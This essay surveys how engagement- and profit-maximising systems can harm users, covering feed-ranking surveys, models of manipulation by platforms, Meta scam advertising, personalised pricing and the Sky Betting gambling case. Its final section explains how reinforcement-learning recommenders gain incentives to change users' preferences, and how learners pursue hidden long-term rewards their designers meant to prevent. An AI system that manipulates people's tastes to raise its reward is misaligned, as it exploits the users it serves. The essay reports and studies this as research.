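In the model, a user looks at a stream of posts or videos. She has a considered preference about how long to stay (system 2) and a faster-acting impulse to see one more item (system 1). After each item, there is a probability p that the impulse makes her continue to the next, whatever she would prefer on reflection. Otherwise, she decides whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content.

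An item she still wants is worth v to her on average. Each item takes time she could spend on something else worth W to her. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but each still takes time she could spend on that alternative.

A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an overrun, which lasts p/(1 − p) items:

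net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If she expects the net benefit to be negative, she doesn't open the app. In an example with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, she wants ten items on average, and the platform makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Overrun | Session length | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
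| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | none, she stays away | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who tests each change against the previous version sees longer sessions every time, until users abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises session length always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

The platform could also have reached an average of 20 items by making content that people want for longer. With q = 0.95 and no moreishness, the average session is 20 items long and the net benefit is 20. Average session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't tell from that number whether it has doubled the user's benefit or reduced it to zero.

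Moreishness isn't always bad in this model, since content that grips people is often better too. Suppose the value of each item rises from 2 towards 3 as moreishness rises from 0 towards 1. With no moreishness, the user's benefit is 10. It peaks at about 14.7, when p is 0.68 and she looks at about 12 items. But a platform that maximises session length raises p to 0.95, where she looks at almost 30 items and gets no benefit.

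Tracking retention gives users little protection in the model. People leave only once their benefit falls below zero, so a firm that watches for departures could still take nearly all of that benefit. Real users may be worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users correctly predict how much they will overrun, and someone who keeps underestimating it would keep coming back at a loss.

They also treat the considered preference as the person's real one. Somebody could reasonably object that an hour of silly videos is a real pleasure, whatever she thinks of it the next morning. Session length is still a poor measure, because people also spend longer than they intended on things they aren't enjoying. The model leaves out any change in the user's tastes over time, which matters for systems whose later rewards depend on changing the user.

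### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues looked for such a gap in February 2023 by surveying 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

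Some people choose to follow angry accounts, and comparing against recent tweets from the accounts they follow allows for this. The table gives the main differences in standard deviations. A positive number means that Twitter's ranking contained more of what was measured than the newest tweets did.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 |
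| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. If time spent were a good proxy for what people want, users should have clearly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking selected. They preferred them only very slightly overall, and on politics they preferred the newest tweets. This is evidence of a modest gap between time spent and people's stated wishes, though the ranking seems to have done a reasonable job for non-political tweets. It doesn't directly test Kleinberg and colleagues' model, since nobody measured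 whether impulses caused the extra time.

Survey answers are also a proxy. People may answer as the reader they would like to be, and they may not want what is good for public debate. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by how much the person said they wanted them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This is weak evidence of what a full feed ranked this way would look like, because the re-ranking had only about twenty tweets to draw on, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally.

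Epstein and colleagues found a wider gap on X in September and October 2024, using a different method. They asked 715 Americans about their personal values, such as caring for others, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds' posts. People's own values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with those the ranking amplified (−0.15). The negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

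The weights may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, which suggests that many people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but a formula that weights them so heavily could treat an argument as a sign that the reader wants more of the same. Epstein and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since they had labelled engagement data from only 149 participants and did not test cause and effect.

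### When a platform knows more than the buyer

Twitter's ranking may have failed its users because it relied on poor information about what they wanted, but better information doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) studies a profit-seeking platform that knows something about its products that buyers don't.

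In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, every product is either good or bad, and the buyer finds out which by using it. A good product never disappoints her. A bad one eventually produces unmistakable bad news, as when the sole of a shoe comes loose. But some bad products are *glossy*, which means that something, such as an attractive design or a cost that arrives later, hides the bad news for a while. They give the example of mobile games such as Candy Crush, with their polished graphics and easy early wins. Glossiness wears off at random at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average, and bad news can then arrive as usual.

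The buyer reasons well from her own experience. Suppose she knows that half of all products are good and that half of the bad ones start out glossy. She uses a product long enough for any ordinary bad one to have shown its faults, and nothing goes wrong. The product is either good, which had a probability of 0.5, or glossy, which had a probability of 0.25. Her confidence that it is good rises from 50 per cent to 0.5/0.75, or 67 per cent. The platform raises the price to match, because in this model it can always charge exactly what the buyer expects the product to be worth.

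When the platform has only the information the buyer has, it offers the product she rates highest until bad news about it arrives, and then moves on to the next. She overpays for some products and underpays for others, but she breaks even because her beliefs are right on average.

Now suppose the platform has data on thousands of similar customers and can tell from it which products start out glossy for someone like her. It must choose between offering her a glossy product and one that isn't glossy, and she thinks each is 50 per cent likely to be good. The platform knows that the glossy product is bad and, by the same arithmetic as before, that the other has a 67 per cent chance of being good. It may still offer her the glossy one, because it is certain to keep her satisfied for now, whereas the other has a one in three chance of being an ordinary bad product that soon disappoints her. Acemoglu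 and colleagues call this pull towards the glossy product the *manipulation effect*.

The *helpfulness effect* creates the opposite incentive. The platform knows that the buyer will eventually discover the glossy product's flaws and stop paying for it, so the platform has a reason to steer her to something better.

How long glossiness lasts determines which effect is stronger. If it wears off quickly, the platform uses its extra knowledge to direct buyers to better products than they could have found themselves, which raises its profits and leaves buyers better off. If it lasts, the platform's profits still rise, but buyers lose more than the platform gains. Since profits rise in both cases, a firm can't tell from its profits whether its data are helping customers.

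A larger catalogue can be worse for buyers. With the proportions above, a quarter of products start out glossy, so a platform with two products has a 44 per cent chance of having at least one glossy product, and one with ten has a 94 per cent chance. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, when glossiness lasts and buyers rate the products about equally at the start, adding products to an already large enough catalogue makes buyers worse off. In most economic models, more choice helps buyers or at least does not harm them.

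A simplified example with invented numbers, which ignores changes in prices and beliefs, shows why it matters so much how long a customer takes to discover that a product is bad. A shop can sell her either a glossy but bad product, which earns it 5 a week, or a good one, which earns it 2 a week. She will keep buying for up to 20 weeks but will leave for ever if she discovers that the product is bad. The good product earns 2 × 20 = 40. If she takes 4 weeks to discover that the glossy one is bad, it earns 5 × 4 = 20, and the shop does better by selling her the good one. If she takes 12 weeks, the glossy product earns 5 × 12 = 60, and the shop does better by misleading her. The two products earn the same if she takes 8 weeks.

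The shop's software might not do what is best for the shop. A myopic system compares 5 with 2 every week and always sells the glossy product, even when the good one would earn the shop more over 20 weeks. A system that counts all 20 weeks sells the good product if discovery takes 4 weeks and the glossy one if it takes 12. Looking further ahead therefore protects this customer only if she learns quickly.

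So prediction is most likely to help people when they can judge a product soon after buying it. Ana will know within a few runs whether her new shoes hurt, and she can return them and leave a review. But she might take a year to notice that a subscription has doubled in price, and she may never find out whether a vitamin pill did anything. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, mentions credit cards and subscription programmes with delayed costs, which websites can direct to the users most likely to find them attractive.

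The most questionable assumption is that buyers, who reason flawlessly about their own experience, learn nothing from the platform's choice of which product to offer them. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if buyers did learn from this choice, they could treat any offer other than the product they rate highest as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could not then use its extra data. The researchers consider the assumption realistic because most people don't understand what platforms can infer about them. That seems right for now, though they leave open whether it would remain so as people got used to such platforms.

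The model also assumes a single platform that can charge the most a buyer is willing to pay, with no rival to undercut it or expose the glossy product. It assumes that the platform identifies glossy products perfectly, although the authors say that their main results hold without this. The paper does not measure how long glossiness lasts in real markets, but it is useful because it identifies the time buyers take to discover that a product is bad as something worth measuring.

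### Scam advertisements at Meta

Fraud is an extreme case of a product that looks better than it is. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The reporting won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints it. According to one document, Meta projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. According to another, users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning those with clear signs of fraud.

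According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system tries to match advertisements to each user's interests. The system records a click on an advertisement for a fake investment scheme in the same way as a click on one for a tent. A model that predicts responses then rates the person as a likely customer for another scam, so the system can target gullible people without anyone having told it to look for them.

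People at Meta chose how to treat advertisers suspected of fraud. The company banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. If those estimates were accurate, nine in ten of the advertisers rated at 90 per cent were fraudsters, and the rule let all of them go on advertising. Meta made suspected fraudsters below the threshold pay more to win an auction. These "penalty bids" meant that Meta sold fewer scam advertisements but earned more on each one. In the earlier example, the seller of the useless supplement would have to beat the exercise course by a wide margin.

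Reuters reported that in the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue, or about $135 million. According to a document from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost.

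Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but gave no corrected figure. He said that the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that tests after Meta introduced penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months.

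Meta's reply makes it hard to say how large the problem was. Meta doesn't dispute that personalisation sends more scams to people who click on them, but the published figures count advertisements and revenue, so they don't show how much money people lost because of it.

A second investigation, in December 2025, suggests that Meta could have removed many more of these advertisements. In 2024 the company set up a team to deal with fraud by advertisers in China, and during the second half of that year scams and other banned content fell from 19 to 9 per cent of its Chinese advertising revenue. The company disbanded the team after what one document called a "follow-up from Zuck", meaning Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. By the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble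 their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China.

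## Measured effects of targeted advertising, prices and offers on buyers

A firm with strong reasons to manipulate its customers may still be bad at it. To measure how much individual targeting changes what people buy, researchers need experiments that randomly assign advertisements, prices or offers to real customers. Firms publish few such experiments, and the best-known study of personality targeting did not fully control who saw which advertisement.

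### Advertisements matched to personality

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested whether advertisements sell more when they suit the viewer's personality. Their three Facebook campaigns reached more than 3.5 million people in total.

Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages they had "liked", though not by personality. The researchers had a database of Likes from millions of users who had taken a 100-question personality test. People who liked the television series *Stargate*, for instance, tended to be introverted, and those who liked a page called "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers picked ten such Likes for each end of a trait and aimed their advertisements at people who had them.

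The first campaign promoted a British beauty retailer to women. The researchers prepared some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and Facebook showed both kinds to each audience over seven days.

| Audience | Advertisement | Women reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Matching | 762,197 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverts | Mismatching | 762,218 | 62 | 8.1 |
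| Extraverts | Matching | 814,308 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts | Mismatching | 791,270 | 90 | 11.4 |

Women who saw an advertisement matched to their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched one. Among introverts, the retailer spent £7.80 on advertising per sale with the matched version and £15.93 with the other. But very few women bought anything, so matching added only about five purchases for every 100,000 women reached. Matching made no difference to clicks, so a retailer judging the campaign by clicks would have concluded that personality didn't matter.

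The second campaign promoted a crossword app and matched advertisements to people's openness to experience, which is how much someone prefers novelty to convention. People who saw the matching advertisement were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as people who saw the other one. Nearly all of the increase came from people low in openness, 0.96 per cent of whom installed the app after the matching advertisement, compared with 0.41 per cent after the other. People high in openness installed it slightly less often after the matching advertisement, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

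The third campaign targeted a games company's existing audience of people who liked similar games. Their Likes suggested that they were fairly introverted, so the researchers replaced the company's text about "intense action" with one about winding down after a hard day. The install rate rose from 0.32 to 0.37 per cent. The campaign didn't include an extraverted audience, so the new text might have worked better regardless of personality, although Matz and colleagues offer separate evidence that this doesn't explain the whole difference.

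The researchers consider their estimates conservative because they judged each person by a single Like, while a platform could use a whole history. But they chose the Likes most strongly associated with each trait, and matching ads to traits may have less effect on most people, whose traits are less extreme.

### Who decided which people saw each advertisement

In a 2018 letter to the same journal, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the groups were not comparable. The researchers chose the audiences and the advertisements, but Facebook's software selected which members of each audience saw which advertisement, and it selects people it predicts will respond.

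Suppose an audience of 1,000 introverts includes 100 already shopping for make-up. If the software shows one advertisement to 60 of them and the other to 30, the first will sell more even if the two are equally persuasive. An experimenter who sees only the sales would wrongly attribute the difference to the wording.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. The pattern in the first campaign gives them some support, because each set of advertisements did better with the audience it was meant for. If the software had merely found better customers for one set, that set should have done better with both audiences. To produce the observed pattern, the software would have had to find keener shoppers for the introverted advertisements among introverts and for the extraverted ones among extraverts. This is unlikely to happen by accident,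 but the software is designed to pair people with advertisements they respond to, so it could have done so.

The second campaign is more vulnerable to the objection. In the low-openness audience, which accounted for nearly all of the effect, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people and the mismatching one 8,926. Random assignment with equal odds would have produced groups of about the same size. The groups in the first campaign were much closer in size, but even equal groups can contain different kinds of people.

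The same problem affects the testing tools that platforms sell to advertisers (Braun and Schwartz, 2024). In an ordinary A/B test, the platform randomly divides users into those who may see advertisement A and those who may see B. Its software then picks the most promising people within each group, and the promising people for A may differ from those for B. Advertisers can use the result to compare how well the advertisements do once the platform has found an audience for each, but psychologists can't use it to determine which wording is more persuasive to a given person.

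So matching advertisements to people's personalities may well work, but these campaigns don't show how effective it is. A convincing test would fix in advance who sees each advertisement, and few outsiders can make a platform do that.

### How much advertising changes purchases

Researchers can measure the effect of a whole campaign more reliably. In Meta's Lift tests, the platform sets aside a random group of people who can't see the campaign. It then compares that whole group with everyone who could have seen the campaign, including people the software never picked to see it, so the software's choices can't distort the comparison.

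In 663 large experiments of this kind on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020, the median campaign raised purchases and similar final outcomes by about 5 per cent. The median increase for early steps, such as viewing a page, was 29 per cent. If 200 people in a group of 10,000 would have bought a product anyway, a 5 per cent rise means 210 buy it. The median experiment involved about 7.3 million people, so the rise can add many sales, but most buyers in the typical campaign would have bought without the advertising.

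The same experiments show how inaccurate comparisons can be without random groups. Analysts tried to estimate the effects by comparing people who had seen the advertisements with similar people who had not, using thousands of facts about each user. Their better method put the median effect on purchases at 24 per cent, nearly five times the effect the experiments measured. Adjusting for the data Facebook had logged did not fully correct for how it chose who saw the advertisements. This is a good reason to take the objection to the personality study seriously.

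The 5 per cent effect and the 54 per cent gain from personality matching are percentages of different things, so they are not directly comparable. The personality study counted purchases that came through the campaign, whereas a Lift test also counts people who would have bought anyway. Suppose better-matched advertisements bring the campaign above 15 extra buyers instead of 10. Purchases due to advertising rise by 50 per cent, while total purchases rise from 210 to 215, or about 2 per cent.

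Some advertising has almost no effect because it reaches people who would have bought anyway. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported in 2015 on experiments in which eBay switched off its paid search advertisements in some regions. The advertisements brought purchases from new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on frequent customers who, like customer A in the uplift example, bought just as much without the advertisements, and eBay lost money on them on average.

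Better data make targeting more efficient. Most purchases happen on the advertiser's own site, and the platform learns about them only if the advertiser reports them. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data* (2022) compares advertisements that Meta's software used these reports to aim at likely buyers with ones it aimed at people likely to click on a link. Without the purchase data, each additional customer cost the advertiser roughly a third more.

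None of these numbers can be used to tell whether the advertising informed people or exploited them, but they are evidence against the claim that a typical campaign can steer the typical person at will. An average effect of 5 per cent could still include a large effect on a few people.

### Personalised messages written by AI

Matz and colleagues needed people to write a version of each advertisement for each personality. A language model can write thousands of versions at almost no cost, which leaves open whether those versions work.

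*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, published in 2024, tested AI-written advertisements for an iPhone. Participants rated how effective each message was and stated how much they would pay for the phone. When the message suited extraverts, each standard deviation of extraversion was associated with a $33 increase in the amount participants said they would pay. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average person and someone more extraverted than five in six people. The corresponding figure for openness was $19, but its uncertainty range included zero. Participants did not have to buy the phone, and people often say they would pay more than they actually would.

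Other recent tests have used political advertisements. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, four groups of British participants, one of 440 people and three of about 800, each rated ten advertisements that looked like Facebook posts, and found the ones that matched their personality more persuasive. To justify using ratings, the paper cites a review of earlier research in which ratings of this kind had a correlation of 0.41 with people's attitudes or intentions. A correlation of that size accounts for only about a sixth of the variation, and people who intend to buy something do not always buy it.

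Telling people about the targeting may not protect them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes follow-up studies in which matched advertisements kept an advantage even when participants had been warned. If the same holds for shopping, a label saying "we chose this advertisement for your personality" would make the influence less covert without removing its effect, which bears on the view that manipulation must be hidden.

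There is also evidence that tailoring adds little. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts reported an experiment with more than 8,000 people in which GPT-4 wrote political messages, some of them tailored to the reader's personal details. The messages changed people's minds, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive on average than the others. Personalisation may add little when the general argument is already good.

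These tests used older models, and newer ones may tailor messages better. A larger limitation is that the researchers measured ratings of single advertisements, which are a poor guide to whether people buy the product.

### Does a profit-maximising recommender leave buyers worse off?

For *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems* (2021), Xiaochen Zhang, Pedro Ferreira, Miguel Godinho de Matos and Rodrigo Belo worked with a large telecommunications company that rented films to customers through their televisions. The company randomly varied the films' prices and which films appeared in prominent places on the screen, so the researchers could separate the effect of a film's position from that of its price and its popularity.

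The researchers wanted to estimate *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what she actually pays. Someone who would pay £5 for a film and gets it for £3 has a surplus of £2. A recommender can raise sales and still lower total surplus if it moves people from films they value well above the price to films they value only slightly above it.

The experiment showed that price mattered less to customers when a film was in a prominent position. This gives a company a reason to fill those positions with films on which it earns more. The researchers used the measured demand to simulate several recommenders. In the simulations, customers got less surplus from a recommender designed to maximise profit than from one designed to maximise consumer surplus, but no less than from several common alternatives, such as a list of bestsellers or of the highest-rated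 films.

The assessment of the recommender therefore depends on what it is compared with. The company could have served its customers better, but replacing its recommender with an ordinary bestseller list would not have helped them. The estimates come from real purchases, but the simulated recommenders were never tested on real customers. Films are also a favourable case because they are cheap and viewers know within two hours whether they liked one, which limits the role of the glossy products in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

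### Individual prices

A shop can also earn more from the same product by charging customers different prices. To do this well, it has to estimate how each customer's chance of buying falls as the price rises. It can charge random prices for a while, record who buys, and train a response model with price as a feature.

For example, a rucksack might cost the shop £30. At £40, the model predicts a 3 per cent chance of a sale to Ana and the same chance for another customer, Ben, so the expected profit from each is 30p. At £50, it predicts 2.6 per cent for Ana and 1 per cent for Ben. The expected profit rises to 52p for Ana but falls to 20p for Ben, so the shop charges Ana £50 and Ben £40. The shop estimates only how quickly people with similar records stop buying as the price rises, and never learns the most that Ana or Ben would pay.

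Personalised prices don't harm every buyer. The next table shows three invented customers for a product that costs the shop £10. If the shop must charge everyone the same, its most profitable price is £40.

| Most the customer would pay | Surplus at a single price of £40 | Individual price | Surplus at individual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 | £20 | £55 | £5 |
| £40 | £0 | £35 | £5 |
| £20 | £0 (doesn't buy) | £15 | £5 |

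Two of the three customers are better off with individual prices, including one who could not otherwise afford the product. But the combined surplus of all three falls from £20 to £15, while the shop's profit rises from £60 to £75.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra ran a field experiment at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site that sells subscriptions to businesses. They randomised the price for new customers, trained a model on the results and on what customers had told the site when they registered, and then tested the model's prices on other customers. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), they estimate that individual prices raised expected profit by 19 per cent compared with the best single price. More than 60 per cent of customers were better off, but the losses to the rest were larger in total. The experiment is good evidence that individual prices can raise profit, but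 ZipRecruiter's customers were firms buying a service for work, and they may respond to prices differently from people shopping for themselves.

It is less clear how many shops do this. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, published early findings from a study of "surveillance pricing", based on documents from companies that sell pricing tools and advice to retailers. These companies had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops, and their tools could use a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets. In one hypothetical example, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of her search results. She pays the same price for a given thermometer as anyone else, but she may not see the cheaper ones.

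The study established that such tools were being sold and what data they could use, but it did not measure how many shoppers paid a different price as a result or how large the differences were.

In December 2025 the non-profit groups Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative reported that Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, had shown shoppers different prices for the same items. In their investigation, 437 volunteers put the same groceries in their baskets at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23 per cent above the lowest. At one shop in Washington, a dozen eggs cost some volunteers $3.99 and others $4.79. Instacart said it set these prices at random and did not use personal data. It ended its price tests later that month.

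If Instacart's account is right, the prices differed between buyers at random and were not personalised. But random prices also give a shop the data it needs to personalise prices later. A customer comparing receipts with a neighbour couldn't tell whether her price was random or chosen for her.

A price difference does not by itself show that anyone exploited a weakness. Cinemas charge students less, and few people object. Suppose Ana pays £50 for the rucksack because she leaves for the mountains on Saturday and has no time to look elsewhere. She may resent the price, but she understands her need and judges that the rucksack is worth it. If she pays £50 because the app shows a false warning that the price will double at midnight, the shop has profited from a mistake it caused. Both situations make her less sensitive to price, so a model trained on sales would raise her price in either case.

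Companies can exploit people with low prices too. A free bet may harm a gambler who is trying to stop, precisely because it costs nothing.

### The gambler who sued Sky Betting

A man whom the English courts call RTM asked several gambling companies, including the online betting company Sky Betting and Gaming, for the data they held about him. The records he received from Sky Betting and Gaming, and those lawyers later obtained, show in unusual detail how the company marketed to a vulnerable customer.

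The records filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets, according to The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025). He was labelled in them as a "high-value" customer whom the company wanted to "win back" when he stopped betting. The company began sending him marketing emails with free bets and special prizes at the end of July 2017 and had sent at least 1,389 by the end of 2018, an average of more than two a day. He often deposited money as a direct result, and he lost £46,000 gambling.

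Computer Weekly's *High Court* quotes much of the evidence and the judgment. Sky Betting kept about 500 pieces of behavioural data on each customer it tracked, and updated them continuously. Its marketing team used "propensity modelling", another name for response prediction, and fed customers' reactions to past offers into later campaigns.

The company also had a system that was supposed to stop marketing to people at high risk. It never flagged RTM, even though he was spending all the money he could get, because it relied on financial thresholds that a man of modest means could not have reached. Meanwhile, the marketing model had identified him as worth pursuing. Witnesses for the company accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be among those most at risk.

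As with Meta's scam advertisements, this could happen without anyone deciding to target vulnerable people, because compulsive gamblers bet often and respond to offers. In a separate case about Sky Betting's use of advertising cookies in early 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded the company for processing people's data without consent but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

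RTM sued Sky Betting over the cookies on his devices, the use of his data and the direct marketing. On 23 January 2025 the High Court ruled that all three had been unlawful because he had not given valid consent. The company had records of him clicking "accept and close" on a cookie notice in April 2017 and, a year later, scrolling through new terms and a privacy notice and ticking every box. He could not remember doing so, and said he would have ticked the boxes to make the text go away.

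The judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, found that his gambling problem had impaired his decisions about the marketing as well as about betting. She accepted that he wanted the offers and perhaps even craved them, but held that this did not amount to free consent. She also accepted that he was astounded to learn of the company's "operation to play his own behaviour back to him as targeted marketing". This is relevant to manipulation because he could see the emails but didn't know about the profile behind them.

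Flutter, which had bought Sky Betting in 2020, said that it had made significant changes since 2019 and fundamentally disagreed with the judgment. The company appealed, and on 21 April 2026 it won on every ground. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the customer did something to indicate agreement, such as ticking a box, and that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what the customer was thinking, and the customer's vulnerability is irrelevant to whether they consented.

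Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the judgment, objected that the High Court's test had no clear threshold. Companies could not know how impaired a customer had to be before his consent became invalid, and the law generally holds adults with legal capacity to their unwise decisions. He also thought that protecting problem gamblers this way should be left to Parliament. The objection about uncertainty is strong for a company that has no way of noticing a problem, but weaker for one that collects hundreds of facts about each customer's betting. Sky Betting had argued that what a company knew, or ought to have known, should matter. The court rejected this for consent, but suggested that using someone's data might be unfair if the company should have known that something had compromised his ability to choose.

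The Court of Appeal found no evidence that cookie data had shaped the emails and offers RTM received from Sky Betting. The company's evidence was that it used cookies to personalise advertisements on other websites and social media, and RTM had not complained about those. Sky Betting had built its profiles mainly from customers' own transactions with it, so a ban on tracking people across the web would have done little to stop the emails.

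RTM's claims that the company used his data unfairly are still unresolved, and on 28 September 2026 the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) recorded that he had permission to appeal on some of his points. One of the questions he raised is whether consent has a subjective element. The High Court had postponed the issue of compensation, so no court has yet decided how much he would have lost without the emails, and therefore what their uplift was for him, which nobody can observe directly.

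## How systems trained for long-term engagement can change what people want

RTM was already gambling when Sky Betting began sending him offers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that recommenders can go further and change what people want. A system trained by reinforcement learning acts on the world to raise its reward, and a social media feed does this by acting on the user's brain. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) quotes a 2019 talk in which Russell said that such a system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable", which makes it easier to choose posts you are sure to click on. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell wrote that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, and that the consequences include the resurgence of fascism.

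It is fairly easy to show that a system can increase engagement by changing what people want, but much harder to show that real systems have learned to do this. Tastes change slowly and for many reasons, and a recommender may gain far more engagement by learning what someone already likes.

### From recommendation to changed preference to reward

Suppose a video feed shows Ana one post today and another tomorrow. If it shows her a recipe today, there is a 20 per cent chance that she clicks. The recipe doesn't change her tastes, so the chance that she clicks tomorrow is 30 per cent. An alarming video about food additives has a 10 per cent chance of a click today, but it worries her enough to raise tomorrow's chance to 50 per cent. Over the two days, the feed gets an average of 0.5 clicks if it starts with the recipe and 0.6 if it starts with the alarming video. A myopic system, which counts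 only today's clicks, shows the recipe, while a system that counts both days' clicks shows the alarming video.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams to find such incentives without knowing the numbers. A square in the diagram stands for a decision, a diamond for something the objective counts and a circle for anything else that matters. Ana's diagram has two paths:

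- today's post (square) → today's click (diamond)
- today's post (square) → Ana's tastes tomorrow (circle) → tomorrow's click (diamond)

The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over Ana's tastes if its effect on them is a means of getting clicks. To test for this, Everitt and colleagues separate that effect from everything else the post does. Start with the best policy, which shows the alarming video. Now imagine that Ana sees the video but her tastes develop as if she had seen the recipe. The expected number of clicks falls from 0.6 to 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the incentive exists. In general, there is such an incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

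E[U with X as it would be after d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total reward and E means the expected value, given what the system knows when it decides.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to something the objective counts. If engineers remove tomorrow's click from the objective, the feed no longer has an incentive to influence Ana's tastes, although it may still change them as a side effect.

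A path only makes an incentive possible. It doesn't show how strong the incentive is, or whether the system would gain by making Ana more worried or less. Even a strong incentive may never affect what the system does, for instance if there are easier ways to get clicks.

One way to break the path is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts Ana would have made with her original tastes. Changing her tastes would then bring no extra reward. But the model must describe Ana as she was before the feed influenced her, and *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that such models usually learn from past user data. Those data already reflect how people react to recommendations, so the system could still adapt its behaviour to how it influences them.

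### Learners that change their own data

A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the second possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean any change that an algorithm causes in its own data, including changes in users' interests or in the mix of users. For example, a news service that promotes inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, and its predictions then improve because the remaining readers are more alike.

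A myopic learner should not respond to an incentive whose reward comes only later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a small game in which a learner's reward depends on its current and previous moves.

| Current move | Reward if it cooperated last round | Reward if it defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | −1 |
| Defect | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting raises a learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers gave each learner credit only for the current round, so it should have learned to defect. A learner that cooperated had found a long-term strategy that the researchers meant to prevent.

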